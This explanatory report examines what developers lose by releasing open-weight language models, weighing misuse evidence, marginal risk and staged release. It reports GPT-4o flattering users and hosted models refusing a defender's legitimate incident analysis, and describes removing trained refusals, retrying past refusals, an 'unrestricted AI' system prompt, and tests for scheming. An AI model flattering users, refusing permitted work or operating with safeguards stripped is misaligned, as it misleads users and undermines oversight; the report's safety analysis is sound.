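# Releasing open language models: what developers lose control of, and how they can encourage safety reports

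## What a developer gives up by publishing model weights

An open-weight language model is a text-generating AI system whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. Meta's Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss are examples. Most people instead use hosted models, which stay on servers the provider controls and are reached through a website, an app or a programming interface (API). The two kinds are now close in ability. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence, the best closed models lead open-weight ones by less than a year on prominent benchmarks, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the usual lag at only several months. A company that publishes such a model's weights therefore gives the public a system close to the best available and gives up most of its means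 of supervising that system.

### Weights, derivatives and the people who handle them

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. When someone types a question, software converts the words into numbers, combines them with the weights in a long series of calculations, and turns the result into the next piece of text. Anyone with the weights and a suitable computer can run the model. The larger of the two gpt-oss models has 116.8 billion weights, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), and they fill a file of about 65 gigabytes. Training it took 2.1 million chip-hours on high-end chips, but it can run on one such chip. The smaller model needs only 16 gigabytes of memory, which many personal computers have.

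People often call any downloadable model "open source". Strictly, the developer of an open-source model must also publish the code, documentation and information about the training data, under a licence that lets anyone use, study, change and share the model for any purpose. Experts still disagree about which of these pieces are essential. The Llama models don't meet the strict definition because Meta attaches restrictive licence conditions and releases code for running the models but not for training them. But a developer loses exclusive control over how a model is used once it publishes the weights, whatever else it keeps back. For this reason, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes open models from closed ones by whether their weights are released.

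Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new data, which changes its behaviour. It needs far less data and computing power than the original training, so a law firm can fine-tune a general model to draft contracts, and volunteers can adapt one to a language the developer neglected. The resulting model is called a derivative. People also make derivatives by merging two models or by compressing one to run on cheaper hardware, and they can make further derivatives from any derivative.

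A model card is the document that a developer publishes with a model to state its intended uses, test results and limits. OpenAI normally issues a "system card" for its hosted products, but says it used the term "model card" for gpt-oss because other people would build the systems around the model and make their own decisions about safety. These systems often include a guard model, a separate model that checks prompts or answers and blocks those that break a policy. The guard model is not part of the main model's weights.

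One company often does nearly everything between training a hosted model and delivering its output to the user, but an open-weight model involves more parties. The developer uploads the files to a hosting platform such as Hugging Face, which stores and distributes them. A downstream developer downloads them, may fine-tune them, and may also upload the result for others. Kapoor and colleagues distinguish three places where the model can then be run, which are the user's own machines, general-purpose cloud servers, and specialised services such as Together or Amazon Bedrock that run models for their customers. Someone else may build an application on top, and the person using it may not know which model is answering. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) observes that these stages often lie in different jurisdictions, and that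 a single party at any stage can introduce harmful behaviour. This makes it harder to work out who is accountable for a harm.

### One release that OpenAI could reverse and one that it could not

Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI conceded in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update was sycophantic, flattering users, validating their doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions.

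OpenAI's checks before launch had missed the problem. The update did well on standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it, but no test measured sycophancy. A few expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, and the company launched it anyway. Staff watched usage and user feedback for two days after the rollout finished. Late on Sunday night, they responded to what they had seen by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The whole episode lasted roughly five days.

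In August of the same year OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b, and Casper and colleagues count over 3 million downloads of it a month from Hugging Face. Downloads don't measure the number of users, since one company's servers may fetch the same file many times and a single copy may serve thousands of people, but every copy works without OpenAI. If gpt-oss-120b had turned out to flatter its users as GPT-4o did, OpenAI would have had no central record of conversations to watch, and it could not have edited the system prompt on other people's machines or moved their traffic back to an older model. It could still have published a corrected version and asked people to switch. OpenAI knew this beforehand and acknowledges in the model card that if attackers fine-tune the models for harm, it can neither add mitigations nor revoke access.

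The comparison slightly favors hosting. The GPT-4o fault came in an update, so OpenAI had a known earlier version to return to. Even so, OpenAI delivered the faulty version to a huge audience before anyone stopped it. Central control shortened the mistake but did not prevent it.

### Five controls, before and after release

A provider that runs its own model can log requests, look for patterns of abuse and connect them to an account. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), co-written by Z.AI, which develops open-weight models itself, notes that even such a provider sees little of what customers finally do with the answers. When the model runs elsewhere, its developer sees nothing by default. A specialised model-running service knows which models its customers use and could agree with the developer to monitor that use, but a model on a private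 computer sends no record to anyone.

After publishing a model's weights, a developer can still gather some indirect evidence of misuse. Tse and colleagues suggest that developers study misuse of comparable hosted models, monitor publicly posted derivatives, and share warnings with each other. Researchers are also developing marks that might help a developer recognise its model when others use it. A developer can learn from these signals that a kind of misuse exists, but not how common it is. It will learn of most problems on private machines only if someone who encounters them reports them.

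**Refusing a user.** The provider of a hosted model can require users to identify themselves, limit how fast they send requests, and block them at any time. A developer of open weights can set conditions in a licence or usage policy, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss, but people with bad intentions can ignore them, and the developer can't then block those people from using the model. Limits on who may download a model are also hard to enforce, and Kapoor and colleagues cite Meta's release of its first LLaMA model in March 2023 as evidence.

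Hardware costs still prevent some people from running the largest open-weight models. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) estimated that running Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest of its time, required at least eight top-end chips at about $25,000 each, before servers and electricity. But anyone who can afford to rent the hardware can do so, and small models distilled from DeepSeek's R1 (trained to imitate it) can run on a personal computer. More troubling, Tse and colleagues point out that one capable team can make an unsafe derivative and post it for download by people who lack the skill to make it themselves.

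**Adding outside filters.** Providers of hosted models commonly place guard models and other filters between the user and the main model, where the user cannot reach them. A developer can publish the same tools with its weights. Casper and colleagues consider this very valuable, but note that anyone running the model can trivially disable the tools. The operator therefore decides whether to use a filter. OpenAI tells businesses that some of them will need extra safeguards to match the protection built into its own products. A careful business will install filters, but an operator whom they are meant to stop will leave them out.

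Safeguards built into a model's weights go out with every copy, but whoever runs a copy can decide whether to use any others. Tse and colleagues conclude that safety training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests, is the only mitigation that continues to apply after release. That is slightly too strong, because in their own framework they also credit developers who keep hazardous material out of the training data.

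**Changing the model.** A developer that publishes a model's weights can still change the model, but so can anyone who downloads them. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, and users received each one without doing anything. A new version of an open-weight model helps only where downstream developers choose to adopt it. Tse and colleagues see no guarantee that they will, even though a flaw in a popular model may already be present in a large share of the applications built on it.

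Anyone with a model's weights can change the model in ways its developer never wanted, such as by removing the refusals trained into it. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can also weaken a model's safeguards without the person doing it intending or noticing this. Some providers of hosted models let customers fine-tune them through an API, and researchers have weakened safeguards that way too, but the provider still holds the altered model and can shut it off. People disagree about how much harm these changes add to what people could do anyway.

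**Withdrawing the model.** A provider can retire a hosted model at any time. The developer of an open-weight model can take down its own page and ask hosting platforms to remove other copies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes removal as a significant barrier to many casual malicious users. However, copies already downloaded keep working, and their owners can share them directly. A developer that keeps a model closed can still release it later, but a release cannot be undone. Of the five losses, this is the only one that cooperation from platforms cannot repair.

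### Flaws, hazards, vulnerabilities and incidents

People who report problems with AI systems use four terms that are easy to confuse. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) treats *flaw* as the broadest, meaning a set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone or something to violate a stated or implied policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects. GPT-4o's flattery is a flaw in this sense because OpenAI's Model Spec, its published guide to how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy.

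A *hazard* is a set of conditions that could lead to harm, with or without an attacker. For example, a clinic might fine-tune a model on its own appointment letters and weaken the safeguards without realising it. This is a hazard even if nobody has attacked the model or been harmed. A *vulnerability* is a flaw that an attacker could exploit. An assistant that reads web pages has a vulnerability if it will obey hostile instructions hidden in one of them, even if nobody has written such a page yet.

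An *incident* is an event that has already happened. For example, people have used deepfake applications to make sexual images of minors without their consent, and each such case is an incident. The definition that the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, gives in *Name it to tame it* covers harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment. Longpre and colleagues use a broader definition that includes policy violations.

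Usage is less consistent than these definitions suggest. Longpre and colleagues define *hazard* and *vulnerability* in the same words, but treat the first as the safety engineer's term and the second as the security specialist's. The OECD defines a hazard as an event rather than a standing condition. People reporting a flaw do not need to resolve these differences. On the reporting form that Longpre and colleagues designed, they answer whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether someone with bad intent could use it, and their answers determine how the case is classified.

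### What openness gives in return

Developers, and the many researchers who want them to keep publishing, accept these losses because publishing weights has benefits. The most familiar is that others can adapt the model. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which rules out most universities and countries, but a small team can fine-tune an existing one. A hospital or bank can also run the model on its own premises without sending confidential records to an outside company. Publishing does make it harder for the developer to improve the model, since it generally lacks the user feedback and conversation logs that providers of hosted models learn from.

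Publishing weights also lets more people decide how a model should behave. The provider of a hosted model decides alone what behaviour is acceptable for everyone who uses it. Kapoor and colleagues argue that decisions this important should reflect more than one company's views, and that downstream developers who can modify a model can set different boundaries. They also expect more competition among the businesses that build on models. Both gains are real but limited by the cost of hardware, and people who can change a model's boundaries can also remove them.

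The case for publishing weights is stronger for safety research. Some work on how models function internally requires the weights, and Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek's R1 with enabling independent safety research on a model near the frontier. A downloaded model also stays unchanged and can't be recalled, which helps anyone checking a result. Providers of hosted models regularly retire old versions, which can make published experiments impossible to repeat.

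Outsiders can inspect an open-weight model for bias and bugs, and compare its behaviour with its developer's claims. The weights alone don't show what data the model was trained on or what it is doing in the world, but they let a larger and more varied group of people examine the model with the same access an attacker would have. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judges that this makes the discovery of harmful flaws more likely, though not certain. A discovery helps the developer only once the developer hears about it.

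## Harm after release and how much of it openness adds

The clearest documented harm from open models comes from image generators, which people have used to make large numbers of sexual images of real people without their consent. Casper and colleagues, citing the Internet Watch Foundation, report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. The evidence for language models is thinner and more mixed, so it matters whether a general claim about harm from "open models" is based on image models or language models.

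### Documented misuse

People made fake sexual images long before open image models existed. Kapoor and colleagues mention Photoshop and a Telegram bot that used older techniques to produce over 100,000 sexualised images of women. Open models made this easier because someone can fine-tune one to depict a particular person, and once that version is available, people with no expertise can use it on a laptop or even a phone.

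Criminals also sell access to open-weight language models, sometimes with misleading advertising. Kommersant's *В даркнете продают обычные нейросети под видом «хакерского ИИ» за $60–700* (2026) describes a study of one "hacker AI" service whose source code had leaked. More than 4,000 people had registered and about 200 had paid. The service ran an open model from the French company Mistral, with a system prompt instructing it to pose as an AI without restrictions. The model paraphrased public articles on cybersecurity, and the advertised network scanning and virus-writing features did not exist. The registrations and payments are good evidence of demand, but the service may have mainly harmed its own customers.

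Thousands of derivatives of open text models have had their safeguards removed, according to Casper and colleagues, and people have built some variants specifically for malicious tasks. The existence of these files creates a risk for the people who download them, though it doesn't show what anyone did with them. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) covers five "uncensored" models that carried malware or instructions to fetch it and had been downloaded 2,428 times in total by 27 November. The attacker added the instruction that launches the malware to the two most popular models only on 26 November. Earlier copies lacked it, so probably far fewer computers were infected than there were downloads.

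People who run models themselves also have to secure them. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes attackers who built an AI agent to take over exposed models, then used those models to steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency. But criminals use hosted models too. In *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026), the security team Cisco Talos analysed prompts from attackers' computers running products such as Claude Code and Gemini. A count of crimes involving open models is therefore not enough to tell how many of them openness made possible.

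### Laboratory results

Tests of hacking ability are more worrying than the record of criminal use. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, measured how far open-weight models trailed closed ones in mid-2026. It used 70 short tasks and several simulated company networks, one of which required a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The best open-weight model at the time, GLM-5.2, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Another open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, sometimes refused a task, but the testers got past this by trying again.

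By December an open-weight model had matched one of the most tightly restricted closed models on some of these tests. Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*, reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot, completed an attack on a small simulated network in three of ten attempts, against two of ten for Claude Mythos 5. Each success cost about $42. Ten attempts are too few to rank the two models, and the networks had no human defenders. Neither model broke into the institute's hardest network, though two closed OpenAI models already had. In an evaluation by NIST, the US standards agency, an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K3, produced none of the most serious type of exploit in 41 attempts, while the most capable models averaged 20.

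Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI tested it on the practical know-how and troubleshooting that dangerous biological work requires. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model, and that the best models tested came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. Making a weapon takes materials, equipment and laboratory skill as well as the ability to answer such questions.

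These tests measure what a model can do under conditions the testers choose, but not how often criminals will use it or what those criminals would have used instead.

### Marginal risk, worked through for phishing

Marginal risk is the risk a release adds to what people could already do without it. In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues proposed a six-step way to assess it, adapted from a method of threat analysis used in computer security. One useful example is phishing, in which a fraudster sends messages that trick people into handing over money or passwords. *Public Safety*, a chapter of a 2024 report by the NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, suggested that open weights might help cyber-attackers most in the near term with phishing and similar deception.

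1. **Identify the threat.** The analyst names the misuse, the people behind it and their resources. Suppose a small gang uses a downloaded model to write false invoices, tailoring each email to an employee's public profile. A state intelligence service would need a separate analysis because it has more staff and other tools.
2. **Establish the existing risk.** Fraudsters sent false invoices before open models existed. The analyst needs to know how often this worked and how much it cost.
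3. **List the existing defences.** Email filters can catch a malicious message whether a person or a model wrote it. A company may also require a second employee to approve each payment.
4. **Look for evidence of added risk.** The analyst compares what the gang achieves using the open model with what it would achieve otherwise. That could mean writing by hand or using a hosted model. A hosted model's safeguards may not help much here, since a polite request to pay an invoice looks like ordinary office work.
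5. **Ask how easily defences can adapt.** Better filters might catch the new messages, and defenders can use open models to build them.
6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.** The answer may depend on how fast models become cheaper, for example, or whether small companies install the better filters.

The comparison chosen in step four can greatly change the result. In the invented figures below, one message in ten gets past the filters, and tailoring a message makes it five times as likely to fool its reader.

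| What the gang can use | Messages sent | Readers fooled per 1,000 messages delivered | Victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 10,000 | 1 | 1 |
| A hosted model | 10,000 | 5 | 5 |
| An open-weight model | 12,000 | 5 | 6 |

The gang sends more messages with the open-weight model because no provider can suspend its account. The open model adds five victims compared with having no AI and one compared with having a hosted model, so openness accounts for one of the five.

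Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published studies of misuse against their six steps and found six of the studies incomplete. The phishing study covered neither existing defences nor uncertainties and gave no evidence of marginal risk. Kapoor and colleagues stressed that such gaps mean a study can't show that open models have increased the risk, but don't make it wrong.

They also worked through two cases themselves. For sexual images made without consent, they found considerable marginal risk and few good defences. For software that automatically finds security holes, they judged the marginal risk low, assuming that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that the balance between attack and defence wouldn't shift dramatically. The first assumption still holds where defenders can use leading closed models before comparable open ones appear. But according to AISI's figures,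 this head start lasts only months, and defenders have to find and repair the holes in that time.

### Why the evidence is hard to gather

Filling in the phishing table with real numbers would require knowing which tool wrote each fraudulent email. A victim can report the message and the loss but usually cannot identify the model. The provider of a hosted model can add a hidden mark to its output, but Tse and colleagues point out that people running an open-weight model can leave out or remove such marks, which makes incidents harder to trace.

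Investigators often rely on lucky finds instead, such as leaked source code or access to an attacker's computer. This skews the record of misuse towards hosted models, whose providers can search their own logs and publish the abuse they find. An abusive image is also visible evidence of harm, while a good phishing email looks much the same whether a person or a model wrote it. So the thin record for language models might mean that misuse is rare, or that much of it has gone unnoticed.

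Experiments can provide some of the missing evidence. In an "uplift study", researchers measure how much better people do at a task with a model than with the alternatives. Kapoor and colleagues cite two such studies from 2024, in which language models gave people no significant advantage over the internet in finding information for a biological attack. Those studies tested the models of that time, so their results may not hold for current ones. Experiments also can't show how many people will attempt an attack.

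### The argument over irreversible release

In 2022 the research group EleutherAI published GPT-NeoX-20B, which it believed was the largest language model of its type that anyone had released. Other groups were withholding their models for fear of harm. EleutherAI argued that outside researchers needed access in order to prevent harm, and pointed to research that earlier releases had made possible. It also argued that keeping models in the hands of companies and governments would not make people safer, because those organisations could do far more large-scale damage with a language model than a random individual could.

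The argument about research remains convincing, but the comparison with a random individual is weaker now that models can do more than produce text. Models that can break into a simulated network for $42 make individuals and small criminal groups much more capable, even if governments can still do greater damage.

A year later, in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) argued for holding some models back. They accepted that openness had brought large net benefits so far and that existing models arguably did not pose the most extreme dangers, but they worried about models that might arrive soon. If one of these proved dangerous, its developer could not recall it, and people who wanted to exploit it would have no reason to switch to a safer version.

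Supporters of open-source software often argue that publication helps defenders more than attackers, because many people can find and fix a fault. Seger and colleagues doubted that this would hold for highly capable models, because attackers could study the published model for weaknesses, while researchers would need much longer to find a remedy. They recommended first giving limited access to researchers and auditors.

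Holding models back has drawbacks, however. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (August 2025) argues that it would leave businesses and public agencies renting essential technology from a few companies, which it calls "digital feudalism". It argues that governments should restrict open models only on strong evidence of unacceptable risk, and that others can also stop harm, such as banks that block suspicious payments. It allows for outside testing before release if necessary. It also claimed that even the best models gave bad actors only "negligible advantages", but the hacking tests of 2026 make that hard to maintain for cyberattacks.

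How much irreversibility matters depends on what people can already download. If an equally capable model is available, publishing another adds little permanent risk. Irreversibility matters much more when a release would make a dangerous ability freely available for the first time. It also matters for dangers nobody has thought of, because a developer can't assess them in advance or undo the release when they appear. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't cover these risks. It also doesn't provide a way to weigh a release's risks against its benefits, so a developer can't decide whether to publish using the framework alone.

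On 30 July 2024, NTIA (2024) advised the US government to monitor open-weight models without restricting those then available. NTIA's *Recommendations* found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out for the future. It proposed that the government choose warning signs for each risk, decide in advance what level would call for action, and use closed models to predict what open ones would soon be able to do. Restrictions work best before an ability appears in an open model, so this advice depends on having enough time between an ability appearing in closed models and in open ones. NTIA called that period the "policymaking runway". It also said that the government lacked the capacity to monitor and respond to many of the risks. In hacking, AISI's 2026 results put the runway at four to seven months, which is very short for making policy.

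More recent proposals tie the degree of openness to testing. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) would let developers release models more openly as they demonstrate safety. Tse and colleagues want open-weight developers to act at lower levels of dangerous ability than closed-model developers, because they have fewer controls after release. But *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026, and found that only one met all four of its proposed testing practices and most met none.

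### Small increases that add up

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned it to perform malicious tasks and concluded that it was not substantially more dangerous than existing open and closed models. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object that this judges a release against a "moving target". Once gpt-oss is available, the next developer can use it as the comparison. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability without publishing comparable tests.

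An open model and a closed one can get the same score but carry different risks, because the closed one normally has filters and account checks around it. A score 1.2 points lower in biology therefore doesn't mean that gpt-oss carries slightly less risk than OpenAI's closed model. Comparing gpt-oss with other open models is fairer, but the result changes with every release.

If each new model raises some risk by 5% over the best one already available, no single release looks alarming, but after ten releases the risk is 63% higher than at the start. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* traces this problem to the choice of baseline. A developer can compare its model with the world before modern AI or with a world that already contains the riskiest models available. The second comparison can make every release look safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable,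 and developers' safety policies are inconsistent about which one they use.

Some critics reject the marginal-risk approach entirely. *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, argues that it normalises a policy that exposes everyone to unacceptable risks. There are only three to ten leading developers, the post says, so one developer's share of the danger is only three to ten times smaller than the total. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, from the research organisation GovAI, argues more narrowly that a company can raise the total risk by weakening its safeguards to match a rival's, even if it believes the total will stay the same. Harm from accidents such as bad medical advice is likely to grow with the number of users, and one company's lower standards could lead several others to lower theirs.

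Given these objections, a small marginal risk is not enough to justify a release. But a developer still needs the comparison to know what withholding its model would achieve. If criminals can already download an equivalent model, withholding a new one does little to stop them and deprives researchers and hospitals of something they could use.

The best reply is to keep the comparison and add a fixed limit. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says that companies or regulators must first settle on a stable level of tolerable risk and then compare marginal risk against it. In the 5% example, if the limit is 30% above the starting risk, the first five releases stay within it but the sixth exceeds it, even though each release adds the same percentage.

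Someone has to set that limit and apply it to every developer, but nobody does yet. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds no established pre-release check on a developer's own decision that a risk is acceptable. Measuring the total risk would also require evidence of misuse, which is hard to collect. Refusing the sixth release would only stop the risk from rising, because nobody can recall the first five. Reducing it would take measures outside the models, such as better email filters or stricter screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

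## Steps before release that keep options open

While a developer holds the only copies of a model, it can respond to a serious flaw by retraining the model, keeping it on its own servers or cancelling the release. Because a release can't be undone, most findings are much more useful before the release than after.

Tests before release won't find every problem. OpenAI's checks missed GPT-4o's flattery, which came to light only after a few days of public use. A developer that publishes weights on the day it announces a model will learn of such a problem too late to withdraw them. If the developer runs the model on its own servers first, it can see how people use the model and still change its release plans.

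### Widening access in steps

Staged release means widening access to a model in steps, with checks between them. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes how OpenAI did this with GPT-2 in 2019, publishing four sizes over nine months while its staff and outside partners studied possible harms. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) gives the time from the announcement to the release of the largest version as 264 days. OpenAI could stop between steps but couldn't undo any of them, because each step released another set of weights to the public.

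Developers now routinely run large models for other people, so they can take the early steps without publishing anything. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, published in 2026 by the AI company Thinking Machines, describes one such sequence of steps. The order can vary, and a developer can stop at any step.

| Step | What the developer can observe | What it can still take back |
|---|---|---|
| Limited hosted access | Requests from a few known organisations | Any tester's access, or the model itself |
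| General hosted access | Requests from the public, linked to accounts | Accounts, features or the model itself |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Requests, plus the data customers use to alter the model | The original and every altered version |
| Access for vetted researchers | Work done on the developer's servers, and whatever researchers report | Access to its servers, but not copies it has handed over |
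| Published weights | Public derivatives and reports from users | Its own download page |

Developers have no agreed standard for when to move from one step to the next, but they could reasonably set conditions based on what each step can reveal. Limited access mainly helps people who defend computer systems. Anthropic gave a small group of organisations early use of Claude Mythos Preview so that they could prepare defences before the public got it. Waiting a few weeks doesn't show that such a step has worked. Commey recommends tying the next step to concrete results, such as tested patches and protection for widely shared open-source software.

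General hosted access lets the developer look for misuse that its testers didn't think of. But if filters outside the model blocked most of the abuse, a low rate of harm is poor evidence about what will happen after the weights are released, when people can switch the filters off. People planning serious crimes may also avoid a service that records them. The developer should widen access further only if the misuse it saw would have been tolerable without the filters.

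Hosted fine-tuning comes closer to showing what people will do with the weights, since customers can train the model on their own data while the provider keeps the files. The provider can reverse this step only if customers can't download their altered versions. Thinking Machines' *Introducing Inkling 2 Small* (2026) states that customers could download theirs only once the company released the model's weights. Casper and colleagues add that a developer preparing for an open release would not normally restrict the data customers use, because it wants to see realistic misuse. This means tolerating some harm, so the developer has to watch closely and cut off the worst cases. It should not go beyond hosted fine-tuning if customers or its own testers can make a version more dangerous than it is willing to publish.

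Testing a model through ordinary prompts gives only a lower bound on the harm it could do. Vetted researchers can learn more when they can inspect and alter the model's internal workings. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* names full-access audits and filtering the training data as the two most important measures available. The evidence to look for from an audit is an outside estimate of the worst that a skilled person could get from the weights.

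Researchers who receive a copy at this step can pass it on, and Solaiman notes that a developer can't fully monitor whether approved users share their credentials or send the files to someone else. Even hosted access needs good security. Stability AI planned to offer its image model Stable Diffusion on its own servers before publishing the weights, but someone leaked them after 12 days.

Tse and colleagues would allow the final step, unrestricted publication, only when the remaining risk is broadly acceptable both for the model and for versions that others might maliciously alter. They would keep a model at one of the restricted steps if its risk is tolerable only with safeguards, and suspend the release if the model crosses a "red line", such as a specified level of help with biological weapons. They also want developers to repeat the relevant tests when the method of release changes.

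Researchers have looked for ways to release most of a model while keeping some control. In a split deployment, part of the model runs on the user's device and the rest on the developer's server, so the developer can withdraw its part. Casper and colleagues report that in work on small models, attackers could easily reconstruct a small hidden portion. The constant traffic between the two parts also slows the model down. A form of encryption could let people hold the files while the developer controls their use, but it is practical only for models more than a thousand times smaller than gpt-oss-120b. For now, a developer that wants to be able to revoke access has to withhold the weights.

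### Whether a delay helps defenders

Z.AI took most of these steps with GLM-5.3. Writing with Tse and colleagues, the company reports that vetted security partners evaluated the model in controlled settings, after which it widened access to include an API and published the weights once it had completed its safety evaluations. Other developers have allowed much less time before releasing weights. Moonshot opened hosted access to Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights eleven days later. Meta released the weights of Llama 3.1 on the day it announced the model, as did DeepSeek with R1 and OpenAI with gpt-oss.

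A head start is useful only if defenders finish their work before the weights come out and before attackers get an equivalent model elsewhere. Commey models this as a race in which each side has a constant chance of finishing at any moment. If defenders take 1/μ years on average, attackers take 1/λ years, and the weights come out after τ years, the chance that defenders get their protection in place first is:

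μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Suppose defenders need three months on average and attackers need a year (μ = 4, λ = 1). A three-month window then gives defenders a 57% chance of a real head start, while an eleven-day window gives them 11%. If attackers also need only three months, the three-month figure falls to 43%. These inputs are invented, and nobody has measured the true ones, but the example shows why a short hosted period may do little for defenders even if it helps the developer find faults.

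Delaying a release can also hold back defenders more than attackers. A state agency might steal a model's weights or train an imitation on its answers, while a small organisation's security staff have to wait. Commey shows that, under his assumptions, withholding a model gives attackers more use of the capability than defenders whenever attackers find substitutes faster.

Hugging Face ran into a related problem in July 2026, after an autonomous AI agent broke into part of its systems. Its staff asked leading hosted models to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. The models refused requests that contained real attack code, so the staff ran GLM-5.2 on their own servers to finish the analysis. One incident can't show how often safeguards block defenders, but a developer offering hosted access can count such refusals and should consider them when making its decision.

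This doesn't mean that immediate release is safer. People with little skill or money may have no substitute for the model, so publication gives them all of the new capability. Each of the four policies Commey simulated, from controlled access to release with few restrictions, came out best under some assumptions. His simulations are therefore more useful for identifying what to measure than for choosing a policy.

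### How Thinking Machines decided to release Inkling

Thinking Machines faced a release decision in July 2026. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) notes that Murati, who leads the company, was at OpenAI when it withheld the full GPT-2. It adds that Thinking Machines may not open all its later models.

Thinking Machines released Inkling, a model with 975 billion weights that accepts text, images and audio, on 15 July, according to its *Inkling Model Card* (2026). People could use the model through an API or download it from Hugging Face, so there was no period when the public had only hosted access. The company's *Introducing Inkling-Small* (2026) announced a second model on 30 July, with similar performance at about a quarter of the size. The company explained its reasoning in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* once both models were available.

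Thinking Machines ran three sets of internal tests. The first measured what the models knew about hacking and about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and whether they could apply that knowledge in realistic settings. The second used a wide range of harmful requests, including tasks in which the models could operate other software. The third paired harmful prompts with harmless ones that looked similar, in 17 languages and in text, images and audio. The company found the results comparable to those of other open-weight models.

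Four outside organisations tested Inkling before release:

- Scale AI looked for general misuse that violated the company's published rules for the model.
- Handshake AI examined conversations with vulnerable users, covering suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and child safety.
- FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in hacking and weapons.
- Apollo Research tested for scheming, sabotage and signs that the model could tell when it was under evaluation.

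Thinking Machines reports that testing found no abilities that would meaningfully increase real-world risk beyond that of existing open-weight models, and no meaningfully weaker safeguards. The company also tested versions of both models with the refusals removed. These versions gave no new help with hacking or weapons tasks and remained comparable to open-weight models already available.

The company then considered marginal risk, meaning the risk Inkling would add to that from existing models. It argued that people could already download models at least as strong in the dangerous areas, and that defenders were already dealing with them. It accepted that matching existing models was not sufficient, and also asked whether Inkling's handling of images and audio, its ease of customisation or its accessibility would make harm easier. Hardware limits accessibility at first, since even the compressed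 version of Inkling needs about 600 gigabytes of memory on specialised chips, but Inkling-Small lowers that barrier.

This reasoning is sound for models below the frontier, and testing with the refusals removed puts Thinking Machines ahead of most developers. But outsiders can't check much of it. The company gives no scores for the dangerous-ability tests and doesn't say what result would have stopped the release. It sums up all four outside testers' work in one sentence. The safety scores in the model card come from sets of harmful or adversarial prompts, so they mostly reflect refusals, which the company says it can't treat as a durable safeguard.

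Thinking Machines has also yet to say, for future releases, what evidence should justify each step, how much uncertainty is acceptable, what change in ability or accessibility should cause a pause, or how to measure whether society's defences are ready. It plans a more detailed framework with conditions for stopping. Without those conditions, a developer can complete every step and publish the model whatever the results.

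In November 2026 Thinking Machines offered a hosted version of Inkling 2 Small, which it described as far more capable than its earlier models, through its fine-tuning service Tinker while keeping the weights closed. It said it intended to publish the weights the following week, once outside testing was complete. This kept open the option not to publish, but a week is very little time to learn from use, and setting a target date before the testers finish puts pressure on the company to publish. Solaiman estimates that substantial research on a system's social effects takes weeks or months, and sometimes years. Thinking Machines argues that the steps have to move quickly or whatever defenders learn will be out of date. Both are right, which is a reason to do as much as possible before the hosted period starts.

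### Keeping hazardous material out of the training data

Before training a model, a developer can search the training data for hazardous documents, such as instructions for making a pathogen more dangerous, and remove them. It can't take this precaution after training. Someone who downloads the model can remove its refusals fairly easily, but to restore missing knowledge they have to find the material and supply it themselves.

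This approach depends on dangerous knowledge coming from particular documents. Thinking Machines thinks this is partly true in biology, where much depends on specific protocols, reagents and experimental results that a model can't easily work out by general reasoning. The company calls this a hypothesis, and a sufficiently capable model might reconstruct what the developer removed.

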